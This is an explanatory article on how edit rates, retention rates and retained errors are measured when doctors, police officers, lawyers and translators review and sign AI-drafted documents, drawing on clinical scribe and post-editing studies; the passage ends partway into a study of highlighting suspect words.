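# Edit rates and retained errors when professionals review AI-drafted documents

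## From machine draft to signed document

An edit rate is the share of a machine's draft that a professional changes before signing it. A retained error is a mistake in the draft that remains after the professional signs. Both terms apply when software writes the first version of a document and a doctor, radiologist, police officer or lawyer, who would once have written it alone, reads it, edits it as needed and signs. This way of working spread quickly in the 2020s. One widely used tool is the ambient scribe, which records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) reports that about 30% of physician practices had one by 2025.

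Everyone involved accepts that a draft may contain mistakes, and the professional who reviews it is supposed to catch them. It is fairly easy to measure how much of a draft professionals change, but much harder to count the mistakes they leave in, because of how these documents are produced.

### The four steps

Clinics, police stations and law offices follow much the same workflow. A machine drafts a document from a source record, and a professional reviews and signs it. The signature makes the document official and the signer responsible for it.

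The source record is the material a document should accurately reflect. For a visit note, it is the audio of the consultation; for a radiology report, the scan; for a hospital summary, the patient's chart; for a police report, the body-camera footage; and for a legal brief, the statutes and decided cases it cites. Some of these records are more complete than others. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, points out that a recording of a consultation lacks whatever nobody said aloud, such as a gesture towards the painful spot, a finding the doctor saw but did not mention, or reasoning the doctor kept private.

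Drafting usually takes several steps. In the ambient scribe Kuhn describes, a microphone turns sound into an electrical signal, which the device measures thousands of times a second. Speech recognition software then works out a likely sequence of words. Further processing groups the speech by speaker and assigns each speaker a role, such as clinician or patient. Finally, a large language model, a program that builds text by repeatedly predicting a likely continuation, turns the transcript into a note in the required format. Each later stage works only from the output of the one before, so a word misheard at the start can end up in the note. The language model produces coherent prose whether or not the content is right, and Kuhn warns that a note may get less scrutiny if it reads as if a clinician wrote it.

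Review is the least standardised step. Some clinicians read the draft straight after the visit, others after seeing several patients. A doctor can check a visit note against their memory of the visit, but a lawyer reviewing a machine-drafted memo has to look up the cases in it. A signature doesn't show whether the signer checked the draft against the source record or only read it.

A signature commits the signer to different things in different professions. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, sets the rule for American hospitals. CMS's *Revised Appendix A, "Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals"* (2009) requires hospitals to have each author take a specific action to verify that an entry in the medical record is theirs and is accurate. A doctor may not authenticate an entry before it is available to read, and letting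 a deadline for objections pass does not count as approval. The passage long predates ambient scribes, and CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) did not change it.

*California SB 524* requires a police officer who prepares a report with AI to verify by signature that they reviewed it and that its facts are true and correct. The AI draft does not count as the officer's statement. *Rule 11* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a signature on every filing by a lawyer in US federal court. By presenting the filing to the court, the lawyer certifies it to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Neither rule specifies which parts of a draft the signer should check or what to check them against.

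### Two texts or three

To calculate an edit rate, researchers first use software to compare the draft with the signed version. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Irvine, compared scribe drafts with the matching final notes using the Myers diff algorithm, which aligns two texts word by word and identifies insertions, deletions and replacements. This step requires no medical knowledge and produces a count of changes, which researchers then convert into a rate using one of several formulas.

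Comparing the draft with the signed note does not yield a count of errors. Among the edits that Guo and colleagues use as illustrations, "Cramping" became "Cramping at night", and "epilepsy" became "refractory focal epilepsy". The patient may have mentioned the nights and the draft left them out, or the doctor may have known about them from an earlier visit, in which case the scribe had nothing to work from. A reader would need the recording to tell which. Unchanged passages are even less informative, because they may be right or the doctor may have missed a mistake.

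Finding retained errors therefore takes a third text, the source record, and someone qualified to read it. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of the labour involved. The researchers recruited 50 doctors to examine 450 machine-drafted notes. Two doctors checked each sentence of a note for support in the consultation transcript, then checked each sentence of the transcript for clinically relevant material missing from the note. A senior clinician settled their disagreements. The notes came to about 13,000 sentences and the transcripts to nearly 50,000, so the search for missing material covered almost four times as many sentences as the search for unsupported ones. The notes were unreviewed drafts. Checking signed versions in the same way would take as long, and finding out what the reviewers had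 fixed would mean checking both the drafts and the signed versions.

Even a check this thorough depends on what the reviewer uses as the source record. Topaz and colleagues recall a case in which older dictation software turned "normal vascular flow" into "no vascular flow", which led to an unnecessary procedure. A reviewer who compared such a note with its transcript would find that they matched, and could discover the mistake only by listening to the audio.

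Most organisations compute only the edit rate because it is easier to obtain. The draft and the signed document are already in their systems, or can be if someone arranges to save the draft, and comparing them takes almost no effort. Checking the document against the source record takes hours of expert time, and the record may be gone. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, note that products differ in whether they keep recordings and transcripts, with automatic deletion preferred where appropriate. Deletion protects sensitive information, including details about relatives who never agreed to be discussed or recorded, and Kuhn adds that stored audio and drafts may become relevant in litigation. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, chose to study documentation partly because anyone can audit a draft against its source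 record, but a visit note can be audited this way only while the recording exists.

Police reports in California are easier to audit. The state requires agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the software and which footage went into it. An auditor can compare the draft with the signed report and, if the agency still has the footage, check both against it.

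### What can happen to a passage

With all three texts in hand, an auditor can sort every passage by its fate. There are five possibilities.

| Fate of the passage | Draft against signed version | Both against the source record |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and kept | Same | Both right |
| Correct and changed | Different | Both right |
| Wrong and corrected | Different | Draft wrong, signed version right |
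| Wrong and retained | Usually the same | Both wrong |
| Wrong because the reviewer introduced the error | Different | Draft right, signed version wrong |

An edit rate uses only the middle column. It therefore doesn't distinguish correct passages that the reviewer kept from errors that the reviewer missed, or corrected errors from stylistic changes and newly introduced errors. The word "usually" is needed because a reviewer can reword a sentence without correcting its error, which counts as both an edit and a retained error. Deleting a sentence that belonged in the document also counts as introducing an error.

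Edits to correct text are not unusual. In interviews for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians described trimming wordy drafts, replacing a patient's everyday words with medical terms and adding detail that insurers want to see. They also softened "due to" into "likely due to", partly as legal protection. That last edit corrected an overstatement if the doctor had voiced doubt in the consultation, but only made the note more cautious if the doctor had sounded certain.

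The correction rate is the share of the draft's errors that the reviewer removed:

correction rate = errors corrected ÷ (errors corrected + errors retained)

Suppose a scribe drafts a note of 40 statements. Three are wrong, and the note also omits the patient's penicillin allergy, which makes four errors. The doctor corrects one wrong dose and rewords six statements that were right, mistakenly changing "right knee" to "left knee" in one of them. The other two wrong statements stay, and the allergy is still missing. The doctor has corrected one of the four errors, a correction rate of 25%, and changed 7 of the 40 statements, an edit rate of 17.5%. Because the rewording introduced a new error, the signed note has four errors, as many as the draft. A colleague who fixed the three wrong statements, added the allergy and changed nothing else would have made four edits instead of seven, with a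 correction rate of 100%.

The correction rate does not include the misplaced knee because that error was never in the draft, so an auditor has to count such errors separately. The formula also counts a misspelt name and a missing allergy equally. To account for severity, Asgari and colleagues classed an error as major if, uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

### Kinds of error and what it takes to notice them

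A fabrication, also called a hallucination or confabulation, is a statement with no support in the source record. Topaz and colleagues give the examples of a physical examination that never took place and a diagnosis that does not exist. An attentive reviewer who was present at the events described should realise that nothing of the kind happened. Without first-hand knowledge, a reviewer cannot recognise a fabrication this way. For example, an invented court decision can have a believable name and a correctly formatted citation, and a lawyer discovers that it does not exist by trying to find it.

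A wrong detail is an error in one element of a mostly correct statement, such as a dose, a date or the side of the body, or a symptom recorded as present when the patient denied it. Some of these errors are absurd enough to be obvious. O'Kane and colleagues cite an orthodontic dictation in which an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day came out as at least ten minutes, which an orthodontist would presumably notice. But 15 mg and 50 mg can both be ordinary doses, so to catch that swap a reviewer has to compare the figure with the record or firmly remember the correct dose.

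In a wrong attribution, the draft keeps the words but assigns them to the wrong person. A clinician's question is recorded as the patient's complaint, or a relative's illness as the patient's own. In one case from interviews by Guo and colleagues, the draft attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. To catch such an error, the reviewer has to remember who was speaking as well as what they said. The error may even seem right because it is familiar, since somebody in the room did talk about a transplant.

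Omissions are harder to spot because they leave nothing on the page to notice. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, argue that a clinician can recognise an addition or a wrong statement in the text, but has to recall the consultation to find an omission, which gets harder after seeing several more patients. A careful reader will notice if a note on an ear examination doesn't specify which ear, but a note that is missing "no chest pain" won't look odd. To find that kind of omission, the reviewer has to go back through the source record or check the draft against a list of what it ought to contain. Deciding what counts as an omission also takes judgement, since a note is supposed to leave out most of the conversation.

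Researchers define these kinds of error differently. Asgari and colleagues count any sentence the transcript does not support as a hallucination, including one that turns a yes into a no. Biro and colleagues separate additions from wrong output, and have another category for text that is accurate but irrelevant or misplaced. Hallucination counts from different schemes are therefore not comparable.

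Reviewers have to look for these errors to notice them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, cites the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" and so overlook problems the machine failed to flag or follow it where it is wrong. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* links the related term automation complacency to people being least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks on hand and when they are at the end of a shift.

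## Measuring how much a reviewer changed

Different formulas for an edit rate can give very different results for the same edits. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) asked resident doctors at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, to improve machine-drafted summaries of hospital stays. The residents changed 31.5% of a draft on average by a count of characters, but only 2.4% by a measure of change in meaning for the same texts.

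### Counting edits

Most formulas start from edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, counted in either characters or words.

A reviewer who misses an error can have a higher edit rate than one who fixes it. Suppose a patient takes 2 mg of the blood thinner warfarin each day, and a scribe drafts "warfarin 5 mg daily". A doctor who corrects this to "warfarin 2 mg daily" changes 1 of 19 characters, or about 5%, and 1 of 4 words, or 25%. Another doctor misses the mistake but likes to put the dose first, and signs "5 mg warfarin daily". Moving "warfarin" counts as two word edits, a deletion and an insertion, so this doctor's word edit rate is 50%, twice that of the doctor who fixed the dose.

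Edit distance counts the fewest changes needed to turn the draft into the final text, which may not be the changes the reviewer made. A doctor might retype a whole paragraph and end up with only one word different from the draft. Another might spend ten minutes checking the draft against the chart, find nothing wrong and sign it, and the edit distance would be zero.

A raw count of edits tends to be higher for longer documents, so researchers usually divide it by a length. Small and colleagues use the longer of the two texts:

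normalised edit distance = edits ÷ length of the longer text

The result always falls between 0% and 100%. Other researchers divide by a different length. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had physicians edit machine-written clinical text and divided the edit distance by the length of the original. Speech recognition researchers use the word error rate, which is the number of word edits divided by the length of the correct transcript. For an edited draft, the equivalent is to divide by the length of the signed version.

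The choice matters most when reviewers mainly add text or mainly cut it. If one doctor only adds 100 words to a 200-word draft and another only deletes 100 words from it, each has made 100 word-level edits.

| Formula | Doctor adds 100 words | Doctor deletes 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Edits ÷ length of draft | 50% | 50% |
| Edits ÷ length of signed version | 33% | 100% |
| Edits ÷ length of longer text | 33% | 50% |
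| Share of the draft that is gone | 0% | 50% |

Residents at NYU Langone mostly cut text from the machine drafts, reducing the average length from 282 words to 237. The draft was therefore usually the longer text, and dividing by its length would have given much the same result as dividing by the length of the longer text. The two formulas would give different results for a scribe whose drafts are too short.

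### Moved phrases and shared phrases

Ordinary edit distance is harsh on rearrangement. If a doctor moves a 30-word paragraph from the bottom of a note to the top, the move can cost 60 word edits, 30 to delete it and 30 to insert it again. Translation edit rate (TER), a measure from machine translation research, counts the whole move as a single edit, called a shift:

TER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) ÷ words in the reference text

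The reference text is the version the machine's output should match. In the warfarin example, TER counts the reordering as one edit instead of two. TER can exceed 100% when a reviewer cuts a long draft to a few lines, because the deletions outnumber the words in the final text.

In translation research the reference is usually a translation that somebody wrote independently. A perfectly good machine translation can then score badly because it uses different words. Human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER) avoids this problem. An editor takes the machine's own output and changes only what is necessary to make it fluent and give it the right meaning, and the corrected text becomes the reference:

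HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts needed to reach the corrected text) ÷ words in the corrected text

Translation researchers have used HTER since 2006 to estimate how much editing a translation needs. HTER editors are told to fix every error in meaning and otherwise leave the text alone. A doctor signing a machine-drafted note has no such instructions, so the formula measures how much the doctor changed, which may be more or less than the draft needed.

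BLEU and ROUGE are two older families of measures that count what the texts share. Both break a text into runs of consecutive words, called n-grams, where *n* is the number of words in the run. With the signed version as the reference, the usual formulas are:

ROUGE-N = n-grams shared by both texts ÷ n-grams in the signed version

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the draft's single words that also occur in the signed version, p₂ is the share of its two-word runs, and so on up to p₄ for four-word runs. The brevity penalty lowers the score if the draft is shorter than the signed version. A variant called ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

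For the two warfarin edits, the edit measures go up as the doctor changes more, and the ROUGE scores go down.

| Measure | Dose corrected: "warfarin 2 mg daily" | Dose still wrong: "5 mg warfarin daily" |
|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 1 of 19 (5%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |
| Word edits | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| TER | 25% | 25% |
| ROUGE-1 (single words) | 75% | 100% |
| ROUGE-L | 75% | 75% |

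Only ROUGE-1 shows more change for the corrected dose than for the reordered sentence, because it ignores word order and scores the reordered sentence as identical to the draft. BLEU, which is meant for much longer passages, is zero for both versions because neither shares a three-word run with the draft.

The measures can also disagree on whole notes. *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles* compared notes that physicians and language models wrote about the same psychiatric cases. Grouping the notes by TER put the human-written and machine-written ones in separate clusters, but grouping them by BLEU or ROUGE-L produced no clear separation. Guo and colleagues object that overlap scores give one total for a note and don't show what content changed.

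### Change in meaning

The 2.4% figure from NYU Langone comes from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers compare two lists, A and B, by treating them as arrows and finding the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way:

semantic change = 1 − (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

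Small and colleagues computed the lists with BioClinicalBERT, a model trained on nearly 2 million clinical notes. They explain that on this scale, a note about pneumonia is closer to one about influenza than to one about a knee replacement. A summary and its edited version are therefore bound to be close, since both describe the same patient, illness and hospital stay. So the 2.4% doesn't measure the share of facts that the residents changed.

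The measure is more useful for comparisons. When the residents edited summaries written by physicians, semantic change averaged 4.9%, about twice the average for the machine drafts. But the measure represents the whole document as one list of numbers, so correcting a dose in a summary of nearly 300 words would probably barely change the result, even if that was the only edit that mattered to the patient.

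### Which edits and which drafts count

Some studies and vendors report the retention rate instead, which measures how much of the draft is left:

retention rate = draft content still in the signed version ÷ all content in the draft

Text the doctor adds doesn't affect retention. If a scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy and the doctor types it in, retention is still 100%. A scribe could score very well by drafting a few safe sentences and leaving the doctor to write the rest.

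Another choice is whether to count formatting changes. A doctor who turns a paragraph into bullet points may alter many characters without changing any facts. The measured change will be zero if the software strips out line breaks and bullets before comparing the texts, but it may be large if the software keeps them.

Researchers also have to decide whether to average the edit rates of individual documents or pool all the words. If a doctor changes 10 words of a 1,000-word note and 50 words of a 100-word note, the edit rates are 1% and 50%, which average 25.5%. Pooling the words gives 60 changed out of 1,100, or 5.5%. Pooling makes sense for estimating total typing, but the long notes dominate the result.

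Even with the averaging method settled, one average fits very different habits. A pooled edit rate of 2% could mean that doctors change 2% of every note. If the notes are equally long, it could also mean that they rewrite one note in 50 from top to bottom and sign the other 49 untouched. The unedited share tells these apart:

unedited share = drafts signed with no change ÷ drafts signed

This measure would be 0% in the first situation and 98% in the second. It depends heavily on what counts as a change, because deleting a single space can move a note out of the unedited group.

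All of these rates usually leave out drafts that nobody signed. The use rate covers them:

use rate = drafts the professional started from ÷ drafts offered

If a system offers 1,000 drafts of equal length, and doctors discard 200 and keep 95% of the text in the other 800, the retention rate is 95% and the use rate is 80%. Counting each discarded draft as zero retention lowers the retention rate to 76%. Both retention figures are valid, but a reader needs to know which drafts each one includes. The discarded drafts may well be the worst ones, so leaving them out tends to make the system look better.

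Templated text has a similar effect. Many clinical notes contain headings, standard phrases and material carried over from earlier visits. In a 500-word note, for example, 300 words might be of this kind and 200 might be about the current visit. If the doctor changes 40 of the 200 new words and none of the others, the edit rate is 8% for the whole note and 20% for the new part.

### A vendor's 98%

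*KnowBench* (Kang and Zhang, September 2026) reports that clinicians kept 97.99% of what an AI system drafted for their visit notes, a figure that depends on nearly all of these choices. The data cover more than a million signed encounters in 13 specialties over more than six months. Kang and Zhang work for Knowtex, which sells the system.

They call their measure effort reduction (ER):

ER = |R(g, f)| ÷ |g|

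Here *g* is the draft, *f* is the signed note and R(g, f) is the part of the draft still present in the signed note. For notes, the unit is the token, a word or part of a word, and the software finds the retained tokens with the longest common subsequence. ER is therefore a retention rate, and it is very close to the form of ROUGE-L that divides by the draft's length, although the paper criticises similarity scores for measuring resemblance instead of burden. The difference is that Knowtex compares each draft with the signed note it became, while the older studies usually used a separately written reference.

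Kang and Zhang describe ER as the complement of HTER, which is true only if the reviewer adds nothing. If a doctor keeps all of a 100-word draft and writes another 100 words, HTER is 50% and ER is 100%. Kang and Zhang address this with a separate completeness measure, the share of the signed note that the system wrote, which here would be 50%.

The headline ER excludes formatting edits, which affected 2.3% of tokens. With them included, ER is at least 95.7%. The average is weighted by content, so long notes count for more. By specialty, ER ranges from 96.8% in psychology and primary care to 98.9% in nephrology. According to the paper, behavioural health notes are the most narrative and least templated, so corrections should be concentrated there if ER measures what it should. But the same pattern would appear if untouched template text were raising ER in the other specialties.

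Kang and Zhang set out a six-item checklist for anyone who publishes an ER figure, but acknowledge that their paper meets only part of it. They withhold the share of delivered drafts that clinicians signed, the completeness measure and the spread of results across encounters. Without these, they concede, a reader can't tell whether the retained text is real clinical content or template text that the clinician never meant to touch. They add that the system feeds earlier signed notes into each new draft, so some of the retained text is carried forward from those notes. The study also measured only clinicians who adopted the product and kept using it.

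The paper proposes using review time to detect rubber-stamping, since high retention with almost no review time would be a warning sign, but it reports no review times. Knowtex audits a sample of signed notes for factual consistency but doesn't publish those results either.

The paper states plainly that "acceptance is not correctness". This is hard to reconcile with its introduction, which describes the clinician's review as an exhaustive expert evaluation of every encounter. If the review were exhaustive, acceptance would be good evidence of correctness. The 97.99% figure supports the claim that these clinicians deleted or reworded very little of the draft in the notes they signed. The estimate is precise because it draws on a million encounters, but it doesn't measure accuracy.

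Knowtex's retention figure also calls for caution because Knowtex feeds clinicians' corrections back into training and tailors drafts to each clinician's past edits. It is therefore training the system on the same quantity that it reports as a benchmark. Retention could rise because the drafts become more accurate or because they sound more like the person signing them, and the figure would look the same in either case.

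Buyers have little outside guidance on what to ask for. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that publishes advice on testing medical AI, recommends nearly 30 measures for ambient scribes in its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, but none is an edit rate or a retention rate. The closest are a formula for length change, (AI note's word count − physician note's word count) ÷ physician note's word count, and a check that the workflow requires review and sign-off for 100% of notes. A clinic could pass that check even if its doctors signed every draft unread. CHAI also recommends counting the notes that contain a clinically significant error, with a target of no known ones at sign-off, but identifying these errors takes expert review.

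### Sorting edits by purpose

Another way to measure change is to count decisions instead of words. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, define an atomic edit as the smallest textual change that comes from a single intention of the clinician. If a doctor changes "left knee" to "right knee" in three places for one reason, that is three word edits but one atomic edit. If the doctor also shortens an adjacent sentence for a different reason, that is a second atomic edit.

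Most of the researchers worked or interned at Abridge AI, which sells an ambient scribe, and they wanted to find out which edits are safe to train a model on. They started from 30,000 de-identified encounters in more than 50 specialties and looked at the doctor's assessment and plan in each note. They used a language model to split the differences between draft and edited text into atomic edits and to describe the likely intention behind each one. They then grouped the descriptions to find recurring patterns, and built a taxonomy with three axes from these patterns and earlier studies.

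| Axis | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | Changes clinical content | Changes format, order or style |
| Grounded or ungrounded (clinical edits only) | The material given to the model supports the change | The change rests on something the model did not have |
| Global or personal | Most clinicians would want it | It reflects one clinician's or group's preference |

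Clinicians make five kinds of edits. They correct factual errors, add missing information, cut accurate but inessential detail, make vague terms more specific (changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy"), and adjust how certain a statement sounds (changing "due to" to "likely due to").

This method does separate the two warfarin edits. Correcting the dose is a clinical edit that fixes a factual error, and it is grounded if the patient or doctor said "2 mg" in the recording. Moving the dose to the front is non-clinical and probably personal. An edit rate broken down this way would be much more informative than a word count, but it still wouldn't reveal the wrong dose that the second doctor left in.

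An edit is "grounded" here if the material the model had to work from supports it, so an ungrounded edit may still be accurate. A doctor might add a test result that arrived after the visit, or correct from memory a dose that the speech recognition software misheard. The dose correction is ungrounded because the transcript supports the wrong figure. Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one ungrounded edit. A low edit rate might therefore mean that the scribe drafted well, or that the doctor didn't bother to add what the scribe could not have known.

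Sorting edits by intention is also less reliable than counting them. Jeong and colleagues tested an automatic tagger against nurse practitioners' judgements, using simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries. The tagger matched the experts in 18 of 24 cases on whether an edit was clinical, but in only 13 of 25 on whether it was global or personal, which is about what chance would produce. The experts were unanimous on only 16 of those 25. On groundedness, the tagger agreed with existing clinician annotations for 117 of 150 edits in one set of drafts. The first two samples are tiny, but they suggest that the tagger is usable now for identifying clinical edits and needs more work on separating global from personal ones.

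Hospitals that want to monitor editing continuously need a cheaper method than expert tagging. Augusto Garcia-Agundez and colleagues proposed one in *A Framework to Monitor Editing of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Medical Documentation* (2026). As Jeong and colleagues summarise it, the framework combines lexical, semantic and clinical edit distances as rough signals that a meaningful edit has taken place, but it doesn't identify what kind of content changed. Combining the distances makes sense because each one handles the warfarin example poorly on its own. A hospital could use these signals to choose which notes to check, but someone would still have to read those notes to find out what kind of content changed.

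Jinoos Yazdany, a co-author of the framework and a rheumatologist at the University of California, San Francisco, described the group's monitoring work at a National Academies workshop in April 2026. Yazdany's slides, which are in the same file as Lee's, in *AI in Clinical Practice*, show that the group tracks edits over time separately for two parts of the note: the history of the present illness, which is largely the patient's account, and the assessment and plan. Yazdany doesn't use the scribe's assessment and plan, because writing that section is part of thinking the case through. For a doctor who works this way, a single edit rate for the whole note would average together a section the doctor always replaces and sections the doctor may hardly touch.

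Yazdany also described a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The doctor and patient decided to stop it, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." Replacing "Continue" with "Stop" takes seven character edits. In a progress note of 5,961 characters, the most recent average in Yazdany's slides, that is an edit rate of about 0.1%. A monitor that flagged only heavily edited notes would miss it.

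## Machine translation post-editing

Post-editing means correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. Translators have done it for decades. *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation* (Mihalache and Varela Salinas, 2026) cites a 1987 estimate that a translator becomes comfortable with post-editing after about 100,000 words. The drafts have since come from rule-based systems, statistical systems, neural networks and now general-purpose language models, but the task is much the same. The translator corrects the draft against the source text beside it. The source, draft and final translation usually all survive, so researchers can count retained errors much more easily than in a visit note.

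### Light and full post-editing

The goal of full post-editing is a translation as good as one a person would have written, while light post-editing only has to produce an accurate, understandable text, even if the style is clumsy. The international standard, ISO 18587 (ISO, 2017), sets requirements for full post-editing and for post-editors' skills. It covers light post-editing only in an informative annex, which gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO has marked the standard for revision.

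Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, gave students instructions for light post-editing based on a draft of the standard. The students were told to keep as much of the machine's text as possible, get the meaning and grammar right, check that nothing was missing or added, and restructure a sentence only if its meaning was wrong or unclear. Even trained people find it hard to limit their changes in this way. Koponen and Salmi describe a study by Flanagan and Christensen in which three trainees understood the rules on grammar and meaning but disagreed about those on style. The trainees said afterwards that they had spent a lot of time on unnecessary stylistic changes.

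### Time, typing and thought

Krings, whose work underlies most later research on post-editing, distinguished three kinds of effort. Temporal effort is the time the translator spends, technical effort is the typing and mouse work, and cognitive effort is the thinking needed to spot a problem and decide how to fix it. Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin (2019), in *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections*, explain that time covers both typing and thinking, and that an edit can require much of one and little of the other. Jumbled word order may be easy to spot but take a while to retype. Changing "may" to "must" in a contract takes a few keystrokes, but the translator may have to work through the whole clause first.

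An edit rate is closest to technical effort. Alvarez-Vidal and Oliver (2023), in *PE effort and neural-based automatic MT metrics*, tested how well it tracks all three kinds of effort. Ten final-year translation students post-edited Spanish machine translations of two extracts, each about 400 words long, from an English news article on foetal surgery. One translation came from DeepL and the other from a system the researchers built. Software logged the students' time, keystrokes and pauses, and the researchers correlated each of these, segment by segment, with HTER, the edit rate that translation researchers use. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures always rise and fall together, and 0 that they are unrelated.

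| Effort | Measured by | Correlation with HTER, researchers' system | Correlation with HTER, DeepL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Keystrokes per token | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Cognitive | Pauses longer than 0.3 seconds | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Temporal | Time per token | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Squaring the correlations shows that edit rate accounted for about 10% of the variation in time per segment with one system and 33% with the other, so how much of a segment changed did not account for most of the differences in time. The pause figures probably make edit rate look like a better guide to thought than it is. People pause between bursts of typing, so someone who types more will log more pauses. A student who read a sentence for 20 seconds and changed nothing would add very little to the pause count.

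In *Post-editing time as a measure of cognitive effort*, Koponen, Aziz and colleagues proposed using time instead of HTER, because HTER can't fully capture the effort of dealing with different kinds of error. But timing alone can't distinguish careful reading from distraction.

### Missed errors and needless edits

Koponen and Salmi report that post-editors in de Almeida's 2013 study failed to make an essential change in 11% to 15% of the cases analysed and introduced a new error in about 5%. In another 16% to 25%, the post-editors made a preferential change, replacing wording that was already correct. The results varied with the language pair.

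Unnecessary edits were even more common in Koponen and Salmi's own pilot, making up 34% of the edits when five students post-edited a 385-word BBC text from English into Finnish. (The 2019 paper gives 38% for the same pilot.) Many of these edits changed the word order or deleted a personal pronoun, which Finnish often allows but doesn't require. The students made these changes despite instructions to do light post-editing.

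More editing can still go with better results. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared two groups correcting French translations of English research abstracts about language technology. One group was 16 experts in the field, and the other was four translators and linguists, a category that included students and teachers of translation. Across all 337 post-edited abstracts, the translators' average HTER was 8.0%, more than 10 points below the experts'. The researchers then annotated every error and edit in the 24 abstracts that both groups had edited.

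| Fate of the passage | Experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Error corrected | 255 | 194 |
| Error left untouched | 68 | 131 |
| Error edited but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Correct text changed, still correct | 99 | 49 |
| Correct text changed to something wrong | 33 | 26 |

These counts give a correction rate of 72% for the experts and 54% for the translators. Minder and colleagues suggest that the translators may have edited lightly because they were following the usual advice to make only necessary changes, or because they lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong. Only the second explains why they left nearly twice as many errors uncorrected as the experts, since correcting an error is a necessary change.

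The experts edited more, but about a third of their edits were to text that was already correct, compared with a quarter of the translators'. The researchers also encouraged the experts to work on their own publications, which gave them an unusual advantage because an author knows what an abstract is supposed to say before reading the translation. With only four translators, the gap between 72% and 54% may reflect differences between these individuals as much as differences between the two professions.

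In the same study, much worse drafts raised the translators' edit rate only slightly. Of the three translation systems, eTranslation produced by far the worst drafts and DeepL the best. The translators changed 10.6% of eTranslation's text and 7.1% of DeepL's, and their finished versions of the eTranslation drafts scored poorly. The experts changed 24.4% of eTranslation's text and 13.8% of DeepL's, and the worse drafts didn't seem to lower the quality of their finished versions.

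Mihalache and Varela Salinas ran a similar analysis on drafts from a language model. They asked 20 students to translate a 127-word German news item on inflation into Spanish with ChatGPT-4.5 and then correct the result in a 45-minute class. The drafts contained 67 errors. The students corrected 37, left 23 in place and replaced 7 with a different error. They also introduced 28 errors into text that had been right, so the finished versions contained 58 errors, only nine fewer than the drafts. Another 37 changes replaced one acceptable wording with another.

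The students were best at fixing errors that were visible on the page. They corrected seven errors of punctuation and typography but only three of tense, leaving nine tense errors in place. Choosing the right Spanish past tense requires knowing when the event happened, and a sentence with the wrong tense still reads smoothly. Professionals would presumably do better, because the students' German was closer to lower-intermediate than to the level their course aimed for.

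All 67 errors come from 12 students, and the results for the other eight are odd. According to the paper, these eight made only correct and necessary changes, but the researchers recorded every corrected ChatGPT error and had none for them. Their drafts would therefore have had to be flawless, while the other 12 averaged more than five errors each, even though everyone used the same text and prompt. The split between missed and introduced errors among the 12 is more informative than any average for the class.

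### Post-edited text and translation from scratch

*Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) summarises earlier research as finding that post-editing is faster than translating from scratch, with equal or better quality. A count of retained errors doesn't show that post-editing is worse, because people also make mistakes when they translate unaided.

Post-edited text still differs from human translation. Translations tend to be simpler than texts originally written in the language, use more conventional phrasing and spell out what the original left implicit. Linguists have long recognised these features, which they call translationese. Toral uses "post-editese" for the corresponding features of post-edited text and describes it as an exacerbated translationese, meaning that it shows these features more strongly than a human translation does.

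Post-editors who follow their instructions keep the machine's wording wherever it is correct, so its vocabulary and sentence structure carry over into the finished text. This makes the text a poor guide to what the translator would have written alone. Because the carried-over wording isn't wrong, an evaluation that only counts errors won't detect it.

### Highlighting suspect words

Software could help reviewers miss fewer errors by pointing to the words most likely to be wrong. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *QE4PE* with 42 professional translators, 24 of whom did the main post-editing task. Of those 24, half translated into Italian and half into Dutch, working on biomedical abstracts and social media posts. The researchers divided them into four groups, each with three translators per language and a similar mix of fast and slow workers.

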